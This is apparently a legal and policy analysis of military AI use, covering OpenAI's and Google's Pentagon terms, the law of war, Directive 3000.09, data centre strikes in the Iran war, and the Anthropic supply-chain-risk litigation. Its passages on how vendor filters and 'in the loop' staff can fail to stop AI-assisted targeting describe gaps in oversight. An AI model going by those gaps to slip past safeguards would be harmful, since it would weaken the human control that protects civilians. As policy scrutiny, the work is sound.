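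OpenAI's contractual wording leads to almost the same result. Its ban applies only where some rule requires human control, so if no rule requires a person to approve each target, the contract doesn't either. It does add a duty to test the system properly beforehand. Under Google's reported terms, a commander who had chosen the area and hour of the attack could claim to have exercised "appropriate human oversight and control". Tom's Hardware reports that, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms. The withdrawal did not give Google any say over how soldiers use Gemini.

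A flat ban would forbid the drones even if they made fewer mistakes than tired soldiers, and the parties could still disagree about what counts as human review. But that disagreement would be about what the army did. Under OpenAI's clause, they would also have to argue about what Pentagon policy required, and the Pentagon writes that policy.

### Can the cloud do what the contract does not?

OpenAI says its technology prevents its models from being used in autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can reach the models only through the cloud, and OpenAI thinks a fully autonomous weapon would need "edge deployment", meaning a model that runs on the weapon itself. The company also says it keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", which includes classifiers it can update, and it has security-cleared engineers and safety researchers "in the loop".

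This improves on Anthropic's position because a company that operates the service might notice a thousand requests to sort Americans by their movements, and could refuse the next one without going to court.

For the drones in the example, the cloud-only rule would also work, because a jammed drone cannot reach a data centre. But the rule does little to restrict a drone with a working link. A large language model is too slow and too big to steer a munition in its last seconds. It would be more useful at headquarters, ranking targets minutes or hours earlier and passing the list to other software that launches the attack, and all of that can happen in the cloud. Maven's users now work with ChatGPT, so few steps may already separate OpenAI's models from the choice of targets.

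A related weakness of classifiers is that they process a request without tracking what happens to the answer. A request to rank the vehicles in a photograph by military importance looks the same whether an officer will study the ranking or a program will send it straight to a drone. Phone location data is easier to classify, since coordinates in Ohio would strongly suggest that the phones belong to Americans.

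The cleared staff could supply some of the missing context, but OpenAI has not said how many there are, which operations they can see or whether they can stop one. "In the loop" could mean that a researcher reviews suspicious traffic every day, or that an engineer is available when the software breaks. Much of the staff's job is to help the customer, and secrecy rules would limit whom they could tell if they saw something wrong.

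It is also unclear how firm OpenAI's discretion is. The company describes it in the blog post, but the contract language it quotes does not mention it, and it fits poorly with Hegseth's demand for models free of suppliers' restrictions. Toh and Mullins quote Michael as saying that "you can’t put the rules and the policies of the United States military" under one company's control, and a filter that only OpenAI can change comes fairly close to doing that.

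If OpenAI's filter blocked a lawful request during a war, the Pentagon would cite the phrase "all lawful purposes" and OpenAI would cite its safety stack. Under Google's reported contract, the government would prevail in such a dispute. OpenAI and the Pentagon may never have to resolve theirs, because an officer whose request ChatGPT refuses can try Gemini or Grok instead.

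## What does the law of war require of military AI, and who enforces it?

When an army attacks targets abroad, what counts as lawful under an "any lawful use" clause depends mostly on the law of war, which binds states whatever they have agreed with their suppliers. Its rules rarely mention software. They impose duties on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, so an officer who acts on a model's suggestion must take the same care to protect civilians as one who acts on a scout's report.

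### Four duties, applied to a model that proposes targets

The most basic duty is distinction, which requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. A building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A model that proposes buildings as targets is predicting which ones meet this test, and some predictions will be wrong. If the model is right 98% of the time and proposes a thousand buildings, about twenty should not be on the list. The army can't use the 980 correct proposals to justify the twenty wrong ones, because the test applies to each object separately. As Just Security points out, finding that one bridge is a military objective does not excuse the attacker from assessing the next.

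Even when a target qualifies as a military objective, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Software may be good at estimating some of the facts, such as how many people are in a building at a given hour. But the law gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against the destruction of an ammunition store, and experienced commanders disagree about particular cases. A model that labels a strike "proportionate" is only applying somebody's judgement, and it probably doesn't show the user whose judgement that is.

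Attackers must also take precautions, which means doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and calling off the attack if they learn that the target is civilian. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so better tools can make this duty stricter. After Minab, an army whose software can compare old and new satellite images in seconds will struggle to argue that it had no time to do so. A missile launcher about to fire leaves little time for checks, but a planned strike on a fixed building usually allows more. Officers who approve planned strikes faster than they can check them largely create the time pressure themselves.

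The last duty is to review new weapons before using them. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) traces the American practice, which is a matter of policy, to 1974 and notes that a Pentagon directive requires it today. The duty is hard to apply to language models. Few people would call Claude a weapon, though a targeting system built around it might be one, and the model changes with every new version. Wood and Hamilton point out that small changes in training data can shift a model's behaviour, and that testing one version can take longer than building the next. They suggest that armed forces place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, so that review runs alongside development. That could work well for a drone maker but would help less with a general-purpose model, because its developer may not know what the army will connect it to.

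All four duties allow for honest mistakes. Tribunals judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time, and war crimes generally require intent or something close to it. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but prosecuted none, because it found that they had not meant to hit a hospital. AI could make such outcomes more common, because data analysts, engineers and officers could each contribute to a mistake without any of them being reckless.

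### Which rules the United States accepts

The most detailed rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Iran hasn't ratified it either. The United States also hasn't joined the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, or the International Criminal Court.

This matters less because much of the protocol also binds states as custom, which is law that arises from what states consistently do and accept as obligatory. The United States accepts distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as custom, but does not accept that custom requires it to review new weapons.

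The United States also interprets some shared rules more loosely than its allies do. The Pentagon's law of war manual treats objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil exports that fund it, as possible military objectives, a position many states reject. A model set up to find targets under American rules might therefore list a refinery that a British lawyer would remove, even though both countries would call their use of the model lawful.

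### When a data centre becomes a target

The same rules govern when an enemy may attack the computers that run military AI. Their protection depends on how they are used, not on who owns them or how the site is labelled. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) argues that there is a serious case for treating a commercial data centre as a military objective if it is "materially sustaining" intelligence processing, planning or AI-enabled targeting, though an attacker must still observe proportionality and take precautions.

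Iran tested this on 1 March, the second day of the war. Its drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain, according to NDTV. Amazon confirmed damage to buildings and power systems. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said the sites supported American military and intelligence networks. SMEX, a digital rights group, reports that later attacks damaged more of Amazon's facilities in Bahrain. It also relays civil society reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centres in Tehran.

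Whether the Gulf strikes were lawful depends on how the buildings they hit were being used, which is not publicly known. The Intercept (2026) could not establish whether the buildings had military uses. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) considers the Iranian attacks likely war crimes. Iran's general claim about Amazon is too broad to justify them. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* notes that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, but a contract with a company does not make every building it owns a military objective. According to Georgia Tech, when a service member uses Claude, the work usually goes to a secure Amazon cloud that hosts secret government data. A regional data centre serving banks in Dubai may have had no part in that work.

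Under the law of war, each site has to meet the same test however large the war becomes. Iran's military command contradicted this ten days after the strikes, when it announced that the scope of its "legitimate targets" would expand as the war spread to infrastructure. According to Just Security, the test is also the same for the aggressor and the victim, so American officials who denounce the Gulf strikes have to apply it to any data centre their own forces hit in Tehran.

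OpenAI keeps some control over its model by serving it only from the cloud, but this makes a data centre more useful to the military and so more likely to become a lawful target. If it does, no contract term can restore the building's protection. Civilian staff keep their immunity from attack unless they take a direct part in hostilities. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* treats the status of both the staff and the stored data as open questions. An engineer who repairs the cooling probably cannot be lawfully targeted, but could still be harmed in an attack on the building. An engineer who tunes a targeting tool during an operation has a weaker claim to immunity.

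### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon has its own rules on autonomous weapons, which apply in addition to the law of war. The Department of Defense's current Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected.

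The requirement of "appropriate" human judgment covers both kinds, and both must pass realistic tests and a legal review. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions are mainly defensive, such as supervised systems that shoot down incoming missiles.

The directive does not require a human decision before each attack, though many people think it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and that human judgment can mean a broader decision about when, where and why to use one. A Pentagon official was therefore wrong to tell NOTUS in June that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

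The definitions are even looser in borderline cases. The directive lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, instead of a single target. If an officer sends drones against one identified armoured column and the software chooses which vehicles to hit, the drones could count as semi-autonomous and skip the senior review. They could not if the officer told them to hunt for any tank of a certain model.

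Targeting software at headquarters is harder to classify. The directive treats pointing out possible targets to an operator as a normal function of a semi-autonomous weapon, but it exempts systems that are not weapons. The Pentagon could put Maven in either category. The three officials would not have to approve it in either case, but if it were classified as a weapon, it would have to meet the directive's testing rules. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The directive would then come much closer to covering the way the US military used AI in Iran.

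The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need", but cannot waive the requirement for human judgment, and no official can waive the law of war. However, the Pentagon can rewrite the whole directive, and President Trump has ordered it to do so. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days from 5 June to issue an update and required a new review every year. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that he was worried a rapid rewrite would shorten testing or limit human judgment, and asked what the Pentagon would do about those risks (Gallego, 2026).

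The deadline passed on 3 September. Wood and Hamilton still described the 2023 review process as current on 23 September, and no replacement appears to have become public since. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so part of any new policy may stay secret.

The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, or change it substantially without the government's approval. Agencies must also terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The first instruction makes it even harder for OpenAI to claim that it controls its own filters.

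A president can easily undo a predecessor's rules. The same document rescinded a Biden-era memorandum and the guidance issued under it, which had lasted less than two years. Those rules had barred certain uses of AI in national security, including removing people from decisions about using nuclear weapons.

### Who enforces the rules?

Military lawyers are in the best position to prevent an unlawful strike, because they advise commanders before it happens. But they do not make the final decision, and their independence depends partly on their superiors. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said he did not want "roadblocks" to the president's orders. Lawyers who review hundreds of proposed strikes a day also have to rely on much the same data as the officers they advise.

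The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate after the fact but cannot order a unit to change anything. The defense secretary can by law halt an inquiry that touches on sensitive operations, but Congress must be told. Trump dismissed the inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general in January 2025.

Congress has more power, but so far it has mostly asked for information. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees about any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (text in AGORA) adds waivers to this list and requires the secretary to explain each one, describe the weapon and give the expected duration. It also covers "any successor directive", so Hegseth cannot avoid this requirement by renaming the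 policy. He could, however, issue a new directive without the reviews, which would leave nothing to waive. He would have to tell Congress about the change, but these provisions would not prevent it.

International courts have little jurisdiction here. The International Criminal Court can try crimes committed on the territory of a member state or by its citizens, and neither Iran nor the United States is a member. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over the war, but its own commanders could then be prosecuted, including those who ordered the data centre strikes.

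The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states that have consented. Iran relied on a 1955 friendship treaty with the United States to sue over American attacks on its oil platforms in the 1980s. In 2003 the court found that the attacks were not justified on security grounds, but it awarded Iran nothing. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2018, so Iran cannot use it to sue over later attacks.

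Courts in allied countries might matter more, since American operations depend on foreign bases. In July 2025 Germany's constitutional court rejected a complaint by two Yemeni men about US drone operations that relied on the air base at Ramstein. The court accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad if an ally systematically breaks the law of war, but found that the evidence did not show such systematic violations. Better evidence about an AI targeting system might lead to a different result, but the ruling would be against Germany and would not order the American military to do anything.

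### Why American judges rarely review targeting

A person asking an American court to review a strike needs standing, which means a concrete personal injury that the court can remedy. The court may also dismiss the case under the political question doctrine, by which judges leave certain decisions to the president and Congress. If the case proceeds, the government can withhold the evidence as a state secret, as it can in a contract case.

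In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan with cruise missiles, believing the plant was linked to Osama bin Laden and chemical weapons. The owners said this was a mistake and sued. In *El-Shifa v. United States* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed their claims without considering whether the intelligence was wrong, because deciding the claims would have meant second-guessing the president's reasons for the attack.

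In *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama* (2010), Nasser al-Aulaqi asked a US court to stop the government from killing his son Anwar, a US citizen in Yemen who was reportedly on a kill list. Despite Anwar's citizenship, Judge John Bates dismissed the case, ruling that the father had no standing and that the case raised a political question, though he admitted that the result was unsettling. The government killed Anwar in a drone strike the following year.

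Judges have reasonable grounds for this caution. They don't have access to the military's intelligence, they work slowly, and voters can't remove them after a bad decision. But it leaves the victims of a strike with very little legal recourse. Congress lets people sue the government for many kinds of negligence, but not for combat in wartime or for injuries suffered abroad. A family that lost someone because of a faulty targeting model would face both exclusions.

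Surveillance cases have a better chance because the people affected may live in the United States and can rely on the Fourth Amendment, but secrecy is still an obstacle. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge by lawyers and journalists who feared the government was intercepting their calls, because they could not show that it was. A person whose movements a model has analysed will usually be unable to prove it either.

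The courts' reluctance also weakens the contract clauses that refer back to the law. A supplier that sues because the Pentagon used its model unlawfully in an attack is asking a judge to decide whether the attack was lawful, which judges try to avoid. A flat contractual ban on attacks without human approval would not raise that question, though secrecy might still defeat the lawsuit.

### What legislators and governments did in 2025 and 2026

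As of April 2026, Congress had passed no law on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on their reliability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic prompted several bills, mainly from Democrats, and some of their provisions went into the Senate's draft of the annual defence authorisation act for 2027. The armed services committee finished the draft on 10 June with support from both parties (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

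The draft would turn the directive's review process into law. Autonomous weapons would have to let a person intervene or take manual control, and would have to record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. The draft would forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. NOTUS reports that the draft would also bar the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States.

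But the draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not require a person to approve each attack. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. It would give much of the testing work to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds. The House version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang considered final passage uncertain.

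In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robots across the armed forces, before Congress had passed the statute that such a command needs. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that, according to a memo of 30 November, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress passes no legislation.

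Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under a conventional weapons treaty whose members decide by consensus. About 30 countries want a ban, and the United States does not. In September 2025, 42 states issued a joint statement calling for "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army publication. NATO's principles refer instead to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", while British defence documents use both "appropriate human oversight" and "meaningful human control". The dispute is about these differences in wording, because "control" suggests that a person can direct or stop a particular attack, while "judgment" might end when the commander launches the weapon.

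The EU's AI Act, the broadest AI statute, excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army using a military version of a general-purpose model therefore has no duties under the act, even though a company that sells the model to the European public does. A supplier cannot rely on the act to help limit wartime use.

In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen. According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement. In 2024, by contrast, the White House put in writing that President Biden and Xi wanted humans to control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The 2024 text had no means of enforcement either, but anyone can check what it covered.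 Because the reported 2026 agreement has no published text, outsiders can't tell whether "involved" meant approving each strike or only switching the system on.

### What a statute could do that a contract cannot

A statute could apply to every model the military uses, including those it builds itself or downloads. If Congress banned autonomous killing, the Pentagon could not avoid the ban by switching from Claude to Grok. A defense secretary could not repeal the ban by memo, and suppliers would have no commercial reason to offer looser terms than their rivals. Congress could also require military units to report incidents they would not disclose to a contractor.

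Congress's control of funding is probably the best means of enforcement. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could refuse to fund particular weapons or uses of AI. Officials who knowingly and wilfully spend money against such a restriction commit a federal offence. Prosecutions are extremely rare, but finance officers and government lawyers take the rule seriously, and they can act on it without asking a judge to evaluate a strike.

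Congress could give Directive 3000.09 the force of law, as it did with the Army's interrogation manual. In 2005, after the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison, Congress limited the Pentagon to the interrogation techniques in that manual but left the Army free to rewrite it. Ten years later Congress extended the limit to other agencies and required the government to publish any revision 30 days before it took effect. President George W. Bush, however, signed the 2005 law with a statement reserving his powers as commander in chief, and a wartime president could do the same with a law on autonomous weapons.

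A statute's effect also depends on its wording. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by enshrining "the centrality of the human" in decisions to use force. The Senate draft only partly does this. It would allow a well-tested weapon to choose its own targets under a commander's general supervision, a role Anthropic's contract would have forbidden for Claude. On autonomous weapons, the draft would therefore give Anthropic less than it had asked the Pentagon for, though the Pentagon would find a statute much harder to drop than a contract term.

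## Did the courts protect a supplier that insisted on limits?

The courts did more to protect Anthropic's civilian and commercial business than its place as a military supplier. Judge Lin in San Francisco stopped federal agencies from carrying out Trump's ban and set aside one of Hegseth's two designations. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, which let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems. Anthropic asked both courts to stop the government from punishing it for keeping its two restrictions, but never asked either court to enforce them.

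### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth based his determination of 3 March on two statutes, and Congress sends disputes about them to different courts. A company that the Pentagon excludes under Section 4713 has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. No other court may review such an exclusion. Section 3252 doesn't restrict review to one court, so Anthropic challenged that designation, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, in an ordinary trial court, the US District Court for the Northern District of California. It filed that case and its D.C. Circuit petition on 9 March.

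The judges had little precedent to work with because, according to Lawfare, no court had interpreted either statute. Lawfare also noted that Section 3252 bars court review when the government limits disclosure of its determination. In this case, government lawyers put the entire record on the public docket, which made it hard for them to argue later that secrecy had kept the Pentagon from warning Anthropic.

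Congress defined a "supply chain risk" differently in the two statutes.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
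| To what | A national security system | Information technology more broadly |
| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Notice to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Required first, unless the secretary finds an urgent national security interest |
| Less intrusive measures | The secretary must find in writing that none is reasonably available | The same |
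| Court | Ordinary federal trial court | D.C. Circuit only |

Congress passed the older statute because it feared that someone would slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military networks. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". In the 2018 Act, Congress left out "adversary" and replaced the older statute's "subvert" with "manipulate", a broader word because people can manipulate a system for innocent reasons without working against its owner.

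### The temporary rulings

Judge Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March, nearly four weeks into the war with Iran. The order, which applies until the final ruling, suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the Section 3252 designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) describes a 43-page ruling in which Lin sharply criticized the Pentagon and used the word "Orwellian".

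The injunction was fairly modest. It returned both sides to their positions before Trump's post and expressly left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed on 2 April to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, but did not ask for an emergency stay. The two sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

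On 8 April, Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao in Washington refused Anthropic's request to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion while they considered the case. They wrote that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", which they did not try to answer yet. They based their order on which side would suffer more in the meantime.

The judges treated the harm to Anthropic as mostly financial. They accepted that the company might lose a lot of money that it could never recover from the government. But they saw no sign that Anthropic had stopped expressing its views, and they quoted Amodei's public assurance that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected. They also cited evidence that the dispute had helped sales, including Amodei's message to staff that Claude was second in the app store.

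The judges thought a stay would force the military to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services". They noted that the Pentagon relied on Anthropic for new versions of a model with built-in safeguards, and that the two sides no longer trusted each other. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", and found that the balance favored the government.

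### What the April order means for wartime suppliers

A supplier can hardly win on those terms, because its losses, however large, fall on one company, and government lawyers can connect almost any military purchase to a war. The judges did not say how close the connection has to be or when a conflict stops being "active". American forces have been fighting somewhere for most of this century, so the reasoning could apply much of the time. The judges' final comparison also left out the contractors who had built Claude into their products and anyone Anthropic's restrictions might have protected.

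The judges probably exaggerated what a stay would have done. The Pentagon was still using Claude by choice when they ruled. As Judge Lin's injunction shows, a court can suspend a designation and still let the military drop a supplier in the ordinary way. The government's best reply is that this is slow. Claude reached the Pentagon largely through other companies, so officials might have had to settle its removal with one contractor after another during a war. That would have been a real burden, but a much smaller one than having judges manage the military's AI supply.

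In the same order, the judges asked both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models after delivering them. So they gave weight to the company's control over Claude before they knew how much control it had. Courts often have to make temporary decisions before all the facts are known, but in this case the uncertainty favoured the government.

American courts have long been reluctant to interfere with the military through temporary orders. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted two restrictions that lower courts had placed on Navy sonar training to protect whales, because it thought the Navy's need for realistic training clearly outweighed the likely harm. Congress encourages similar caution by requiring judges who hear protests over federal contracts to give "due regard to the interests of national defense and national security".

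But a company can win in court against the government during a war. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court made President Truman return the steel mills he had seized less than two months earlier, during the Korean War. Truman had said that a strike would endanger the supply of weapons. However, he had no statute authorizing the seizure, while Hegseth could cite two. The steel companies also wanted their own property back, and a judge can order that more easily in wartime than order an army to keep working with a supplier it no longer wants.

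The refusal of a stay did much to settle the practical outcome. The D.C. Circuit heard argument on 19 May, which is fast for an appeals court, but it twice asked for more written arguments and did not rule until 25 September. By then the Pentagon had nearly finished removing Claude, so a victory would only have let Anthropic compete to return to systems that had already replaced its model.

Henderson noted no dissent in April, yet in September she concluded that Section 4713 did not cover Anthropic's conduct. Wartime deference was apparently strong enough that she was willing to leave in force an exclusion she later considered unlawful.

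In August, Judge Lin refused to delay her final order by even a week, because the government had been under her injunction for five months without identifying any harm from it. This is some evidence that the fears in April were excessive, but it is weaker because the Section 4713 exclusion remained in force throughout and gave the Pentagon most of what it wanted.

### Does a stubborn supplier count as a supply chain risk?

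Judge Lin issued her final ruling in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* on 27 August, four weeks after the hearing that Parloff (2026) recorded. She held that Anthropic did not fit Section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. Michael had argued in his memo that it did, because its "unreasonably restrictive terms" gave it an operational veto. Lin answered that Congress wrote the statute to deal with covert acts and hacks, and that Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She said a technology vendor does not become a potential adversary of the United States by asking awkward questions or insisting on a contract term. Even with the greatest possible deference to the Pentagon, she could find no stated basis for suspecting that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its model.

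The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Rao, found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude posed a risk covered by Section 4713. He pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He also cited a recent dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed a use of Claude in an overseas operation, and said it had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work as needed.

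CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority relied heavily on the ordinary meanings of a few verbs. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. The majority read "manipulate" as only "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as only "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive or secrecy, so the majority asked "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". A company that trains its model to refuse some tasks meets both definitions, because it arranges how the product works and declines to allow those tasks.

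The text gives this reading some support. Congress omitted "adversary" from the 2018 Act and attached "maliciously" to only one of the listed acts. A careless or greedy supplier could extract data without wanting to hurt anyone. But judges usually interpret a general term at the end of a list by the specific terms before it, and after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", "otherwise manipulate" sounds like more tampering. The dictionary meaning is also too broad. Every software company skilfully arranges how its product works, so the Act might then cover almost any supplier, and the main protection left would be the secretary's judgement about which ones endanger national security.

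Henderson devoted her entire dissent to this definition. At the argument in May she had said that she saw no evidence of maliciousness, and had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In September she concluded from the wording and the legislative history that Congress was aiming at "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summary of the case reports her as finding that Anthropic did meet the definition, which is the reverse of her view.)

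She also said that, under the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable presents "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. A supplier could then avoid the label only by giving up its restriction or hoping that the Pentagon does not object to it.

The word "adversary" therefore explains part of the difference between the two courts, because it gave Lin a reason to rule for Anthropic that the Washington judges did not have. But Henderson reached much the same result as Lin without that word, so the broader wording allowed a ruling for the government but did not require one.

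The judges also interpreted the same events differently. Lin gave little weight to the public health agency's trouble with Claude or to the executive's question about an operation. The majority treated refusals and disagreements like these as reasons to doubt the product. CCIA quotes the majority as calling for "more deference" to the Pentagon's national security assessments, and a court that defers in this way is more likely to accept the Pentagon's view of ambiguous events.

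OpenAI says it can block requests with filters it controls. Those filters fit the majority's meaning of "deny" better than Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare did, because the ban was only a written rule. The Pentagon has accepted OpenAI's arrangement and has no obvious reason to designate the company. If the two had a dispute, though, the filters could be evidence against OpenAI, which gives suppliers a legal reason to prefer less effective restrictions.

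### Was Anthropic punished for what it said?

The First Amendment generally bars the government from retaliating against a contractor for its speech. Judge Lin required Anthropic to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have responded the same way without the speech.

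Lin found the evidence of motive overwhelming. The idea of a designation first appeared in the record after the disagreement became public. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his post, and Michael also complained in his memo about the company's statements to the press. The government replied that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly, but Lin did not think it had proved this.

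At the July hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president. The lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no. Lin considered the answer obvious, and wrote that national security is not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

The Washington majority rejected the free speech claim. In its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting stricter AI regulation.

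There is good evidence on both sides. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority, because an official who mainly wanted to silence a critic would probably not have settled for a signed contract. Michael's memo supports Lin, because Michael would have had little reason to list the company's press statements if they did not matter. The Pentagon relied largely on the same memo for both designations, which makes it harder to say that speech motivated only one of them.

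Still, the two courts were judging different government actions. Lin considered Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the Section 3252 designation together. A disagreement over a military contract does not explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor should stop buying it for unrelated work. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, and the contract term is a much more plausible reason for that. The government may have imposed the exclusion mainly because of the contract, and the wider measures mainly as punishment.

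Even Lin protected only what Anthropic said about its restrictions, not the restrictions themselves. She described the Pentagon as "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". A supplier that refuses a term and loses only the contract would therefore have little basis for a claim in either court. It would have a stronger case if officials attacked its opinions and then tried to cut it off from other customers.

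### Notice, urgency and less intrusive measures

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government usually has to warn a company and hear its reply before taking away a legal right. Anthropic had no right to a Pentagon contract, but Lin held that it had a right to compete for government work on the same terms as everyone else, and that the government had damaged the company's reputation while taking that right away.

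Lin relied partly on a ruling that the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier. In that case, the Pentagon had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, on a list of "Chinese military companies". The court found that the government should first have told Hesai the unclassified reasons and let it respond, unless the government could show a specific need to act quickly. Lin saw no reason to treat an American AI company worse. She also thought a warning would have let Anthropic quickly correct the Pentagon's mistaken belief that the company could shut off a deployed model. New versions of Claude created no emergency either, since the Pentagon decides when to install them.

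In September, the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had treated Anthropic fairly because it notified the company promptly after the decision and gave it a chance to object. One difference from the Hesai case may be that Section 4713 expressly allows officials to delay notice in urgent cases. Still, it is uncomfortable that the court insisted on a hearing before the decision for a Chinese company in August, but five weeks later accepted one after the decision for an American company.

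Being able to object after the decision was of little practical use. The court's docket shows that Anthropic's lawyers reported receiving the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration on 4 June. By then about half of the 180 days for removing Claude had passed, and contractors had good reason to replace it without waiting for that decision.

Both statutes also require the secretary to conclude that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Hegseth wrote that they were not, but Lin found no evidence that anyone had considered them. Section 3252 required him to explain the alternatives to Congress, but he discussed none in his six identical letters to congressional committees. The obvious alternative was for the Pentagon to stop buying from Anthropic. The government argued in court that this would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Lin replied that Michael had not mentioned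 that problem in his memo, and that existing purchasing rules appeared to offer ways to handle risky subcontractors.

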